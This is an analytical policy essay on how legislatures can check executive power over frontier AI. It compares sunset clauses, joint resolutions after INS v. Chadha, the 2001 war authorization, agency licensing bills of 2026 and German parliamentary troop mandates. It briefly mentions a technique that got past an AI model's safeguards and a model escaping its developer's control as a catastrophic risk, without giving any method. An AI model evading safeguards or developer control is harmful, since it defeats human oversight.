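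Withdrawing a permission can be expensive. Germany granted its nuclear plants additional output allowances in 2010, then withdrew them in 2011 after the Fukushima accident. In *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act*, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the reversal but required parliament to provide a settlement for companies that had invested in reliance on the 2010 allowances. An AI developer that had built data centers for a system that parliament then banned might make a similar claim. A sunset clause reduces the problem, because nobody can reasonably rely on a permission beyond its end date.

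The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) makes disapproval much harder than it looks in the United States. Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the country after his student visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation under a law that let either chamber of Congress cancel such suspensions. In 1975 the House of Representatives canceled the suspensions for Chadha and five others, without a debate or a recorded vote.

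The Supreme Court struck down this power, known as a legislative veto. It reasoned that the House's vote was legislation because it changed Chadha's legal rights, and that the Constitution requires both chambers to pass legislation and present it to the president. A veto by both chambers also fails, because the president has no part in it. Justice Byron White warned in dissent that the decision would end nearly 200 similar provisions in other laws.

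So Congress now has to disapprove by joint resolution, which the president can veto. A veto is likely because the president or one of the president's own departments usually made the decision. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can then sustain the veto and keep the decision in force.

Congress has used this procedure for arms sales for decades. The president must notify Congress of a major sale 15 days ahead for NATO members and a few other close partners, and 30 days ahead for most other countries. At first both chambers could block a sale without the president by passing a concurrent resolution, but after *Chadha* Congress replaced this with a joint resolution. Opponents must therefore pass a law and be able to override the expected veto, as Kerr (2020) points out in *Arms Sales*. The Congressional Research Service has counted 172 concurrent and 102 joint resolutions of disapproval since 1974.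 Congress has never blocked a sale with a joint resolution, according to a later edition of *Arms Sales* (Kerr 2024).

In 1986, both chambers of Congress voted to block a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override him, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed. The need to override a veto does not fully explain Congress's record on arms sales, though. In 1981, when simple majorities in both chambers could still stop a sale, the Senate voted 52 to 48 to let Saudi Arabia buy American radar planes.

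Resolutions of disapproval have had some effect without passing. In 1986 Reagan dropped Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the Saudi arms package to win votes. A resolution can also force a public debate, the stated purpose of an October 2026 resolution against a proposed nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia (*Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). *Made in the U.S.A* (Giroti, 2026) proposes reversing the default for arms exports by requiring a joint resolution of approval. That would give Congress real control, but it would replace the standing mandate with case-by-case authorization and bring back gridlock.

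The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress disapprove exports of AI chips in the same way it can disapprove arms sales. Judging by those sales, a president could probably allow a chip export even if clear majorities in both chambers opposed it.

### The joint resolution clause in an AI bill

Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, Congress would keep control of the law's scope by approving changes in advance. If the energy secretary redefined the covered systems, the new definition would have no effect until "a joint resolution approving the rule is enacted into law." This satisfies *Chadha* because both chambers and the president take part. An administration could not use a new definition to release a favored company from the testing program, or to extend the program to small developers, without Congress's approval.

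However, the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations could become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a dangerous system might fall below the threshold. The bill would have the secretary plan for these gains, but the threshold would stay the same unless Congress acted on the plan. The judges in Kalkar I warned about this kind of rigid rule. Congress could let the secretary widen the definition without its approval and require approval only for narrowing it, but then the executive could expand its own power.

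The bill also has the reporting requirements and end date of a standing mandate. The secretary would send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it at least once a year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A sunset clause makes a law more cautious only if the situation after it lapses is safer. The executive loses power when a law that lets it act expires, but when this program expired, developers would no longer have to take part in any tests, so a deadlocked Congress would end the oversight by doing nothing.

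Even while the program ran, it would not cover developers' internal use of their systems, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. The bill has not advanced since it was referred to a Senate committee on September 29, 2025, according to *S. 2938* on the tracking site LegisLetter.

### The 2001 authorization for the use of force

The most serious evidence against standing mandates is the Authorization for Use of Military Force, which Congress passed three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It let the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organizations or persons "he determines" planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, or harbored those who did. Its aim was to prevent further attacks on the United States by the same people.

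The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) required a link to September 11 but left the president to decide who met that requirement. It is the only such authorization in American history with no named enemy, geographic scope, end date or list of permitted operations, according to *Jayapal, Massie Lead Bipartisan Effort to Repeal 2001 AUMF, End Forever Wars* (2025), from Representative Pramila Jayapal's office.

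The Bush administration first used the law to invade Afghanistan in October 2001, which the text clearly covered because the Taliban government had sheltered al-Qaeda. It later cited the law for operations against al-Qaeda in Iraq. The largest extension came under President Obama, whose lawyers argued that the law also covered "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, a phrase that appears nowhere in it. According to Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, they had developed this theory while defending the detention of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. They used it to cover al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, in Yemen, and al-Shabaab, in Somalia. Human Rights First's *Authorizing the Use of Force Against ISIS* says that the administration developed the theory so that it could fight new groups without going back to Congress.

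Obama's lawyers then applied the law to the Islamic State (ISIS), which had split from al-Qaeda and was by then fighting it. The magazine Responsible Statecraft points out that ISIS did not exist in 2001. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Looking Back* that a 2021 Brown University study found presidents had used the law for actions in at least 22 countries, including Libya, Syria and the Philippines.

Mahrenholz's objection fits this history well. Each step was a fairly small extension of the one before, and executive branch lawyers could defend it as an interpretation of the law. After about fifteen years, the United States was fighting an enemy of al-Qaeda under a law against the people who had helped al-Qaeda attack New York and Washington.

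The courts did enforce some limits. In 2004 the Supreme Court required the government to give a detained American citizen a chance to contest his status before a neutral decision-maker, and in 2006 it held that the law did not authorize the military tribunals the president had set up. Prisoners with lawyers brought both cases. People in Somalia or Yemen whom the United States might bomb have almost no way to ask an American court whether the law covers them. The farmer at Kalkar, by contrast, could challenge a reactor in court before it was finished. An AI mandate would need to include a similar right to sue, since the export control law the administration used against Anthropic exempts decisions from the usual route to court review.

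Reporting has not made up for this. Congress requires a yearly account of the legal basis for American military operations, and the edition for 2025 is the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). Its entire text on the scope of the 2001 authorization and the groups it covers is "No change." The report is also inconsistent, because its opening summary cites the 2001 law only for detention at Guantánamo and attributes the use of force in Iraq, Syria and Nigeria to the president's own constitutional powers. Later, it cites the 2001 law as the basis for operations against ISIS and al-Qaeda in Iraq and Syria, and for strikes on ISIS in Nigeria on December 25, 2025.

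The authorization was still in force in September 2026. That month, Dixon (2026) argued in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* that successive administrations had stretched it "beyond any reasonable interpretation." Jayapal and Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, had introduced a repeal bill in December 2025, the *Sunset for the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force Act* (2025), but Bomboy reports that it has not advanced in the House.

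### Would an end date have helped?

An end date on the 2001 authorization would have changed who needed to win a vote. Its opponents must now pass a law to end it, and they need two-thirds of both chambers if the president vetoes that law. If the authorization had expired after five years, the president would have needed majorities in both chambers to keep it.

Without an end date, such laws survive because nobody gets around to repealing them. Congress repealed its authorizations for the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq only in December 2025. Senator Mike Lee's office says in *Lee, Kaine, Paul, and Merkley Introduce Bipartisan Repeal of 1957 Authorization* (2026) that an authorization from 1957, aimed at Soviet influence in the Middle East, is still in force although no president has ever invoked it.

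With a five-year term, the law would have come up for renewal in 2006, 2011 and 2016. Congress would almost certainly have renewed it in 2006, with American troops fighting in Afghanistan. But by 2011 members could have demanded to know whether it covered al-Shabaab, and by 2016 whether it covered ISIS, and written the answers into the new law. They might also have renewed the old wording each time to avoid the argument. Congress has repeatedly renewed Section 702, a surveillance power with an end date, most recently in 2024 after long disputes and with some changes.

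Expiry would probably not have stopped most of the fighting, because presidents also claim power under Article II of the Constitution, which makes them commander in chief. In 2025 the administration relied on Article II alone to bomb nuclear sites in Iran, attack the Houthis in Yemen and strike boats that it linked to drug trafficking. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 is supposed to limit such operations to 60 days. A statute still gives a president firmer legal ground, which is why presidents are "more comfortable using an authorization", one commentator told The Washington Times (2025). An end date might have mattered most for Guantánamo, because holding prisoners for decades is hard to justify as an emergency act of self-defense.

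On balance, an end date would probably have slowed the growth of the list of enemies and forced some public votes on it, but most of the strikes would have happened anyway.

An expiry date would constrain the president more in a mandate for commercial AI than in one for military AI, because the president has no comparable constitutional claim to decide what software companies may sell. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from running the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. If a mandate to restrict AI releases expired, the executive would have to find another statute, as it did with export controls in June 2026. If a mandate for military AI expired, a president could still rely on Article II, as with the strikes on Iran.

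But an end date does not stop the executive from stretching a mandate before it expires. The joint resolution clause in the AI bill deals with that problem more directly. If the 2001 law had named al-Qaeda and the Taliban and required a joint resolution to add any other group, Obama could not have used it against ISIS without a vote in Congress.

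## The case for leaving each decision to an expert agency

Someone has to apply a standing mandate to each case, and under the 2001 authorization the president's own lawyers did. Supporters of agency delegation would give that job to a regulator with permanent technical staff, published rules and a duty to explain its decisions.

An expert agency's obvious advantage is knowledge. It can employ people who test AI models all year and remember how earlier ones failed, while members of Congress also have to vote on farm subsidies, fighter jets and much else. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, says he has spent four years learning about AI from experts and companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he still calls himself "far from an expert" and isn't sure that everyone in Congress has done as much.

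An agency can also act between elections and during recesses, and it can reverse its decisions when the facts change. In June 2026 Anthropic needed less than three weeks to train a filter against the technique that got past Fable's safeguards. If Congress alone had held the power to withdraw and restore Fable, it would have had to pass two laws in that time.

An agency also has to give reasons, which is probably the more important advantage. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires federal agencies to publish proposed rules, take public comments and explain the final version. People harmed by a decision can usually ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration on these grounds, because it hadn't properly explained why it dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. Congress doesn't have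 to explain its votes, so if it rejected a model because the company's chief executive had offended the majority leader, the company would have very little basis for an appeal.

Published criteria also let developers know what to build. Nobody outside a small group of companies could know this under the secret framework of August 2026.

This describes the agency its supporters would design. The main bills before Congress would put the regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. The regulator's independence from the White House would then depend entirely on its published rules and the courts.

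### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, count three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ on whether a developer needs permission.

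Schiff's MONITOR Act, whose announcement Targeted News Service carried on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that examine developers, would do the evaluations. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Formalizing that approach would be a real change, though, because a company can hold the government to a statute in court.

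The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing it. Its sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, which makes it the only one of the three proposals with support from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, internally or to the public. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy argues that companies should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

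Because the draft covers internal deployment, a company couldn't avoid the tests by using its best model only in-house. The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep meaningful human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use this authority to ban, in effect, fully automated AI research.

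That is a very large decision to leave to officials. How fast a country wants AI to advance is a question of values, and the reasoning in Kalkar I implies that the legislature should settle it itself. Congress could write the limit into law, or require a joint resolution before CAISI imposed one.

The draft's other weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, though the secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. If Congress had passed such a law when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the delayed measures would have begun in October 2027.

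Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has changed the most. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published in June. They introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill on July 23. The LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called that fast for Congress on any subject. Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of a revised version on November 19. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revision, although Trahan says they are still talking.

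Under the July version, developers would follow their own published safety frameworks, and licensed verification organizations would assess whether the very largest developers' frameworks were adequate. According to the bill tracker BillTrack50, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk." *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critical analysis of that version, notes that these emergency orders could also apply to a developer's internal use.

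Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the verifiers. The bill gave this official 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for the frameworks, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, so the Senate would not vote even on that appointment. The bill's November revision still relies on outside verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

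Sanders and Casar's bill would have Congress make the largest decision itself, by permanently banning artificial superintelligence. Lifting the ban would take another act of Congress. The bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). However, the department would presumably decide which systems counted as superintelligent.

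| Bill | Who decides on a model | On what test | If the government does nothing | What Congress does later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Commerce regulator | Approval after evaluation by private verifiers | The model stays unreleased | Can amend the law; no vote on single models |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce secretary, advised by government evaluators | Government safety standards | A model that has met the standards can go ahead | Can amend the law; no vote on single models |
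| FRONTIER Act | Developer, unless the government steps in | Imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | The developer releases the model | Can amend the law; no vote on single models |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Congress for superintelligence; federal officials for other advanced systems | A ban for superintelligence; federal approval for the rest | Both stay off the market | Must pass a new law to allow superintelligence |

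If an agency is slow or short of staff, it matters a great deal whether a company can go ahead when the agency does nothing. Under American merger law, large companies must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they can merge unless officials ask for more information or go to court. A company with a new drug must wait until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, however long that takes. A statute can soften either default with a deadline.

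The law can treat an agency's silence as approval or as refusal, and both defaults cause problems for AI. If silence counts as approval, an overworked agency will let dangerous models through. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test models before release would bind only as far as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had the staff and tools to keep up. If silence counts as refusal, an administration can keep a product off the market by never answering, without giving a reason that a judge could review. Courts can order an agency to stop delaying, but a frontier model may be obsolete before they do. A fixed deadline, with one extension for which the agency must publish its reasons, would limit both problems.

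Other proposals would move toward agency decisions more slowly or less completely. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 testing bill would postpone the choice about licensing. Under its text on Congress.wiki, the energy secretary would use the test results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

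The Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws, as the Great American AI Act and the July version of FRONTIER would have done to some extent. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because it displaced so much state law. This matters for delegation because state laws may be the only rules left if a federal regulator turns out to be slow, weak or too friendly with the companies. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for this reason.

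### Could a licensing law survive in court?

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, rules that forbid publishing something until an official approves it. Whether this protects AI developers depends on whether releasing a model counts as speech, which the Supreme Court has never decided.

The closest case involved Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s but needed a license under export rules. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that his source code was a form of expression and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its rules before the court reached a new decision, so the panel's ruling never became binding precedent.

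A frontier model has a weaker claim to protection than Bernstein's program. Mathematicians read source code to exchange ideas, while a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, mean almost nothing to a human reader. Other courts have let the government restrict code because of what it does when a computer runs it, even if the code also expresses something. Courts would probably accept a license on this basis if it depended on whether a model could help attack a power grid, but they would almost certainly reject one that depended on the model's political opinions. Refusing a license because a model explains dangerous biology too well would fall between these cases and be harder to judge.

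Even if releasing a model is speech, a licensing law could be constitutional with the right procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore theater owner had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system but said that states could review films in advance under strict conditions. Within a short, fixed time, the censor had to either approve the film or go to court and prove that it was unprotected, and the court had to rule quickly. An AI licensing law would fail these conditions if it set no deadline or left it to the developer to sue.

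Limits on delegation are a smaller risk. Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The only year the Supreme Court struck down statutes for lacking one was 1935. In 2025 it rejected such a challenge to the charges that subsidize phone and internet service for rural and poor customers. An instruction to refuse models that create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties would very likely meet that standard.

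Courts are more likely to block agencies that claim sweeping powers Congress didn't clearly give them. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use an old clean air law to push the country's power plants away from coal. An explicit licensing statute mostly avoids this problem, but using export controls to pull a product from the American market is more vulnerable to such a challenge. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit the growth of capabilities would at least be explicit, though a court might still ask what principle CAISI must follow in deciding how much growth is too much.

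Developers also have a right to due process, which usually means notice of the reasons for a decision and a chance to answer them. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let the company respond. The letter Anthropic received in June 2026 gave no details of the security concern. That is hard to reconcile with the ruling, although suspending a product isn't quite the same as forcing a sale.

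In an emergency the government can act first and hold the hearing afterward, as the Supreme Court ruled in 1908 when it allowed Chicago to seize and destroy spoiled food. Emergency powers like those in the SAFE AI draft would probably be lawful if a prompt hearing followed. To impose fines, however, an AI regulator might have to go to court first. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud through its own judges, because defendants were entitled to a jury.

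Licensing is still an option despite these problems, but together they support a licensing law with narrow criteria, short deadlines, written reasons and fast access to a judge. Supporters of agency delegation want most of these features anyway.

### The case against any prior approval

Many people who accept some regulation of AI still don't want developers to need permission. They would instead require companies to disclose their safety plans, submit to audits and pay for the harm they cause. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the political mood then changed and a consensus began to form around published safety frameworks.

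The Great American AI Act took this approach. It would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and undergo outside audits, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. The head of Fathom, which promotes independent verifiers, argues in a collection of statements on Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He would rather have verifiers compete and the government hold them accountable for real-world results. Audits may begin before Congress passes anything, since the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report.

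The argument from innovation is partly that regulators delay useful products. A regulator that approves a harmful product gets the blame, while hardly anyone notices the useful products it held up, so officials have good reason to be too cautious. Large companies can also afford lawyers and months of testing that would bankrupt a startup, and may quietly welcome rules that keep competitors out. A policy director at NetChoice, a technology trade group, says in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that even audits could put trade secrets at risk.

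Supporters of licensing can reply that very few companies would need a license. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, and none of them is a struggling startup. With so few, it adds, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This is a fairly good reply to the concern about startups, at least while frontier training remains so expensive, but it doesn't address the concern about delay. A six-month review could outlast a model's time at the frontier, so a 30-day review would be much easier to defend.

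Open models are a harder case for both sides. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately. Opponents of licensing say openness lets outside researchers study models and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. An American licensing requirement wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights that Americans could download, so strict rules at home might push users toward foreign models.

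But nobody can recall an open model, which is also the best argument for checking it before release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). No developer can do this for copies on other people's computers. So prior approval makes more sense for dangerous open models than for closed ones, even though it would cover only some of the open models.

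The objection about political abuse has become stronger since June 2026. An official who can refuse a license can also demand favors for granting one, such as a model that flatters the president or early access for political allies. Disclosure rules give officials much less to bargain with, because the company can release its model without their approval.

Supporters of licensing answer that the executive already restricts models without a licensing law, and that published criteria and court review would leave it less room for favoritism. That argument is persuasive only if the law replaces the informal system. If Congress created a careful licensing process but left export controls available for the same purpose, an administration that disliked the regulator's decision could still send a letter like the one Anthropic received. Congress could rule out that use and still keep export controls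 on foreign sales.

Suing a company works well when the harm is moderate and its cause is clear, but no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and the victims might never prove which model had helped to cause it. Fines may not deter much. The Washington Examiner reported that the Obernolte and Trahan legislation sets a penalty of $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual sales. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft from a House Democrat that would make it easier to sue developers for damages. Approval and liability can work together, as in the SAFE AI draft, which would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

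### Who has to prove what

Anthropic has proposed something between licensing and disclosure alone. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The draft defines that risk narrowly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license, and the developer could pay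 them if the payment didn't depend on the results. The evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk.

Under the draft, a judge would hear both sides before the government stopped a release, and an administration could not punish a company merely by withholding an answer. The draft would also fit *Freedman v. Maryland* better than a licensing system does, because the government, rather than the company, would have to go to court.

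Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the leaked draft made safety advocates furious. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and that the company had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Anthropic said that the draft reflected proposals it had publicly supported since June, but agreed to rewrite the wording that would override some state laws.

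The Fable case shows how high the draft's threshold is. The government would have had to show that the software flaws Fable found, and its code for exploiting one of them, put more than 50 people or $1 billion at imminent risk. It would probably have lost, and deservedly so if Anthropic was right that much weaker models could do the same. But the government would face the same difficulty with a model that was dangerous, because without agreed safety tests it is hard to prove that a system is about to cause a disaster.

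So who bears the burden of proof may decide more cases than the choice of regulator. The MONITOR Act bars a developer from releasing a model that it can't get through the evaluation, while under Anthropic's draft the government can't stop a model without proving imminent danger. As long as the tests remain inconclusive, the first rule would sometimes hold back harmless models and the second would sometimes let dangerous ones out. A law could vary the burden with the possible harm, much as the judges in Kalkar I demanded a lower probability of accidents when the damage would be worse. It could require developers to prove their case for models that might help make biological weapons, or whose weights they intend to publish, and put the burden on the government for everything else.

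## Does a vote restrain the government? Germany's troop mandates

Since 1994, the German government has had to get the Bundestag's approval for each mission abroad before sending armed soldiers, a rule known as the parliamentary reservation. The Bundestag has voted on well over 200 requests and appears never to have refused one. The vote may not restrain the government at all, or governments may have learned to request only missions the Bundestag will approve.

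### The 1994 judgment and the 2005 act

The German constitution does not mention votes on troop missions. After the Cold War, the Christian Democrats wanted Germany to join international peace missions, while the Greens and much of the Social Democratic Party (SPD) were very skeptical. When the government sent soldiers to a United Nations mission in Somalia, the SPD, then in opposition, went to court. The Federal Constitutional Court held in June 1993 that the mission needed the Bundestag's approval, which followed in early July, according to *Army on operations*, a history by the German armed forces.

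On July 12, 1994, the court settled the general question by allowing missions outside NATO territory but requiring the government to obtain the Bundestag's consent, normally in advance. *The Bundestag as a Champion of Parliamentary Control of Military Missions* (Wagner 2017) points out that the government won on the substance, while its opponents gained a parliamentary veto. The judges called the armed forces a "parliamentary army" and traced the idea back to 1918, which many constitutional lawyers found rather bold. Ten years earlier, the same court had let the government accept Pershing missiles without a new law.

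The Bundestag can approve a troop deployment more easily than it can pass a law, because it acts alone and by ordinary resolution. The Parliamentary Participation Act, in force since March 2005, sets out the procedure. The SPD and the Greens passed it against the votes of the Christian Democrats, the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) and the radical left.

### From request to recall

To begin a mission, the government must submit a written request stating the task, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their military capabilities, the planned duration and the cost. The Bundestag usually debates the request, sends it to committees, debates it again and takes a roll-call vote, which puts each member's position on record. By custom, consent lasts about a year, and it can also depend on other permissions. The federal government's *Wiederaufnahme der Beteiligung bewaffneter deutscher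 Streitkräfte an der EU-geführten Sicherheitsoperation* (2022), a request to rejoin a mission in Bosnia, allowed soldiers to serve there only while mandates from the UN Security Council and the European Union were also in force.

The Bundestag can accept or refuse a request, but the act forbids it to make changes. The court had given parliament a veto over missions and left the conduct of foreign policy to the government, so members can't order or design a mission. If they think a mission is too large, they have to persuade ministers to rewrite the request or vote against it. Most of the bargaining therefore happens before the request arrives, where outsiders can't see it. Under O'Keefe's proposal for government AI, by contrast, Congress could amend what the president sent.

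The act has a simplified procedure for small missions, under which consent is automatic after seven days unless a parliamentary group or five percent of the members demand a debate. Because silence counts as approval, opponents had to demand a debate to show disagreement, and the party that later became the Left announced that it would do so every time. The procedure has worked only four times, for extensions of missions in Sudan and Darfur in 2005 and 2006.

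The government tried it again in 2015, when it wanted to send a deputy commander to a UN mission in Liberia. The Left demanded a debate on the mandate, which was for no more than five soldiers. The Bundestag's list of roll-call votes, *Namentliche Abstimmungen* (2026), gives the result as 522 to 59, with three abstentions.

In an emergency, the government can send soldiers before the Bundestag consents, but it must request consent without delay and end the mission if the Bundestag refuses, as *Frieden und Sicherheit*, a school worksheet from Jugend und Bildung, explains. In August 2021, German planes had been flying people out of Kabul for more than a week before the Bundestag consented, and the last flight left the next day. In 2015, in a case about a short evacuation from Libya, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government does not need consent for a mission that is already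 over, though it must promptly inform the Bundestag. The emergency rule therefore works better for a long mission than for one that is over in days. It would work even less well for a public release of an AI model's weights, which nobody could reverse after a no vote.

The Bundestag can also withdraw its consent while a mission is under way. It appears never to have done so, but this power is much stronger than Congress's power over arms sales, because the German government cannot veto a withdrawal.

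### The record since 1994

The fullest account of how this has worked is the Bundestag's *Final Report by the Commission* (2015). The commission examined whether the act made Germany an unreliable ally, and counted 138 requests since the 1994 judgment, all approved.

A hundred of those requests came after the act took effect, and the Bundestag debated 96 of them. It settled 93 within two sitting weeks (weeks in which it meets) and 21 within one. Of the 100 requests, 56 were decided within 16 days of the government sending them, and 92 within 30 days. The government often takes much longer to write a request than the Bundestag takes to approve it. So a legislature can vote on individual cases in about the time that the White House's voluntary AI framework allows for testing a model, at least when the government has a majority and nobody can propose amendments.

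A later count shows the same pattern. The Bundestag's *Bundeswehreinsatz im Ausland im BT* (2018) lists 188 requests up to July 2018, of which the Bundestag adopted 187. The remaining request, from the 1998–2002 term, went to committee and never came to a final vote.

Most of the votes extend missions already under way. Between the Parliamentary Participation Act's entry into force and March 2016, members approved 18 new missions and 90 extensions, according to the Bundestag's research service (*Auslandseinsätze der Bundeswehr und Mandatsverlängerungen vor und nach Inkrafttreten des Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetzes*, 2016). The service later counted 167 extensions from 1991 to May 2021 (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2021).

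The Bundestag extended the mission in Iraq in January 2026 (Rudaw, *Germany's Bundestag approves one-year extension of military mandate in Iraq*) and those in Kosovo and Bosnia in June (DPA, *German parliament extends Bundeswehr missions in the Balkans*, 2026). The Bosnia mission has at most 50 soldiers. In November members had half an hour to debate a NATO naval mission in the Mediterranean before a roll-call vote (Hausding, *Fortsetzung des Bundeswehreinsatzes „Sea Guardian“*, 2026).

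Opposition to some missions has grown. In June 2015 the Bundestag extended the Kosovo mission by 532 votes to 60. Ten years later an extension still passed by a margin of 202 votes, 391 to 189, according to *Weitere Beteiligung der Bundeswehr im Kosovo (KFOR)* on abgeordnetenwatch.de.

The rules have hardly changed. The 2015 commission wanted to exempt most work in NATO and EU headquarters, clarify which missions need a vote, and require an evaluation after each one. The Christian Democrats and the SPD introduced a bill to make some of these changes, but Wagner reports that the Christian Democrats had stopped it by February 2017 because they feared it would give the government less freedom instead of more. No later reform appears to have passed. The research service's *Parliamentary authorization of the deployment of armed forces abroad* (2025) still treated the 2005 act as the governing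 law.

### A formality, or bargaining before the vote?

Political scientists disagree about what the lack of refusals means. Klaus Brummer, in *Die begrenzten „war powers“ des Bundestags* ("The Bundestag's limited war powers"), argues that the Bundestag has strong formal powers but is badly placed to use them. In a parliamentary system, the majority chooses the head of government and wants the government to succeed. The opposition may want to block a mission but lacks the votes. *Der Parlamentsvorbehalt bei Auslandseinsätzen der Bundeswehr* (2016) also denies that the rule gave members much real power.

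Another explanation, from Wagner, is that governments request only what they know a broad majority will accept. Ministers consult members of their own parties, and to a lesser degree the opposition, and make concessions on a mission's size or task. They have reason to want opposition votes too, because a mission with broad support is likely to survive a change of government.

Both explanations predict that the Bundestag will never refuse a request, so counting refusals cannot distinguish between them. But they make different predictions about how members vote, what the requests contain and which missions never reach the Bundestag.

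Members' votes mostly support Brummer. When the Greens were in opposition in the early 1990s, their few members voted against every mission. After they entered government in 1998, an average of 4.7% voted no in the first term and 1.2% in the second. Joining the government doesn't explain the whole change, since by 1998, while the party was still in opposition, only 12.7% of its members opposed the peacekeeping mission in Bosnia. But most of the remaining opponents seem to have switched because the party was in government.

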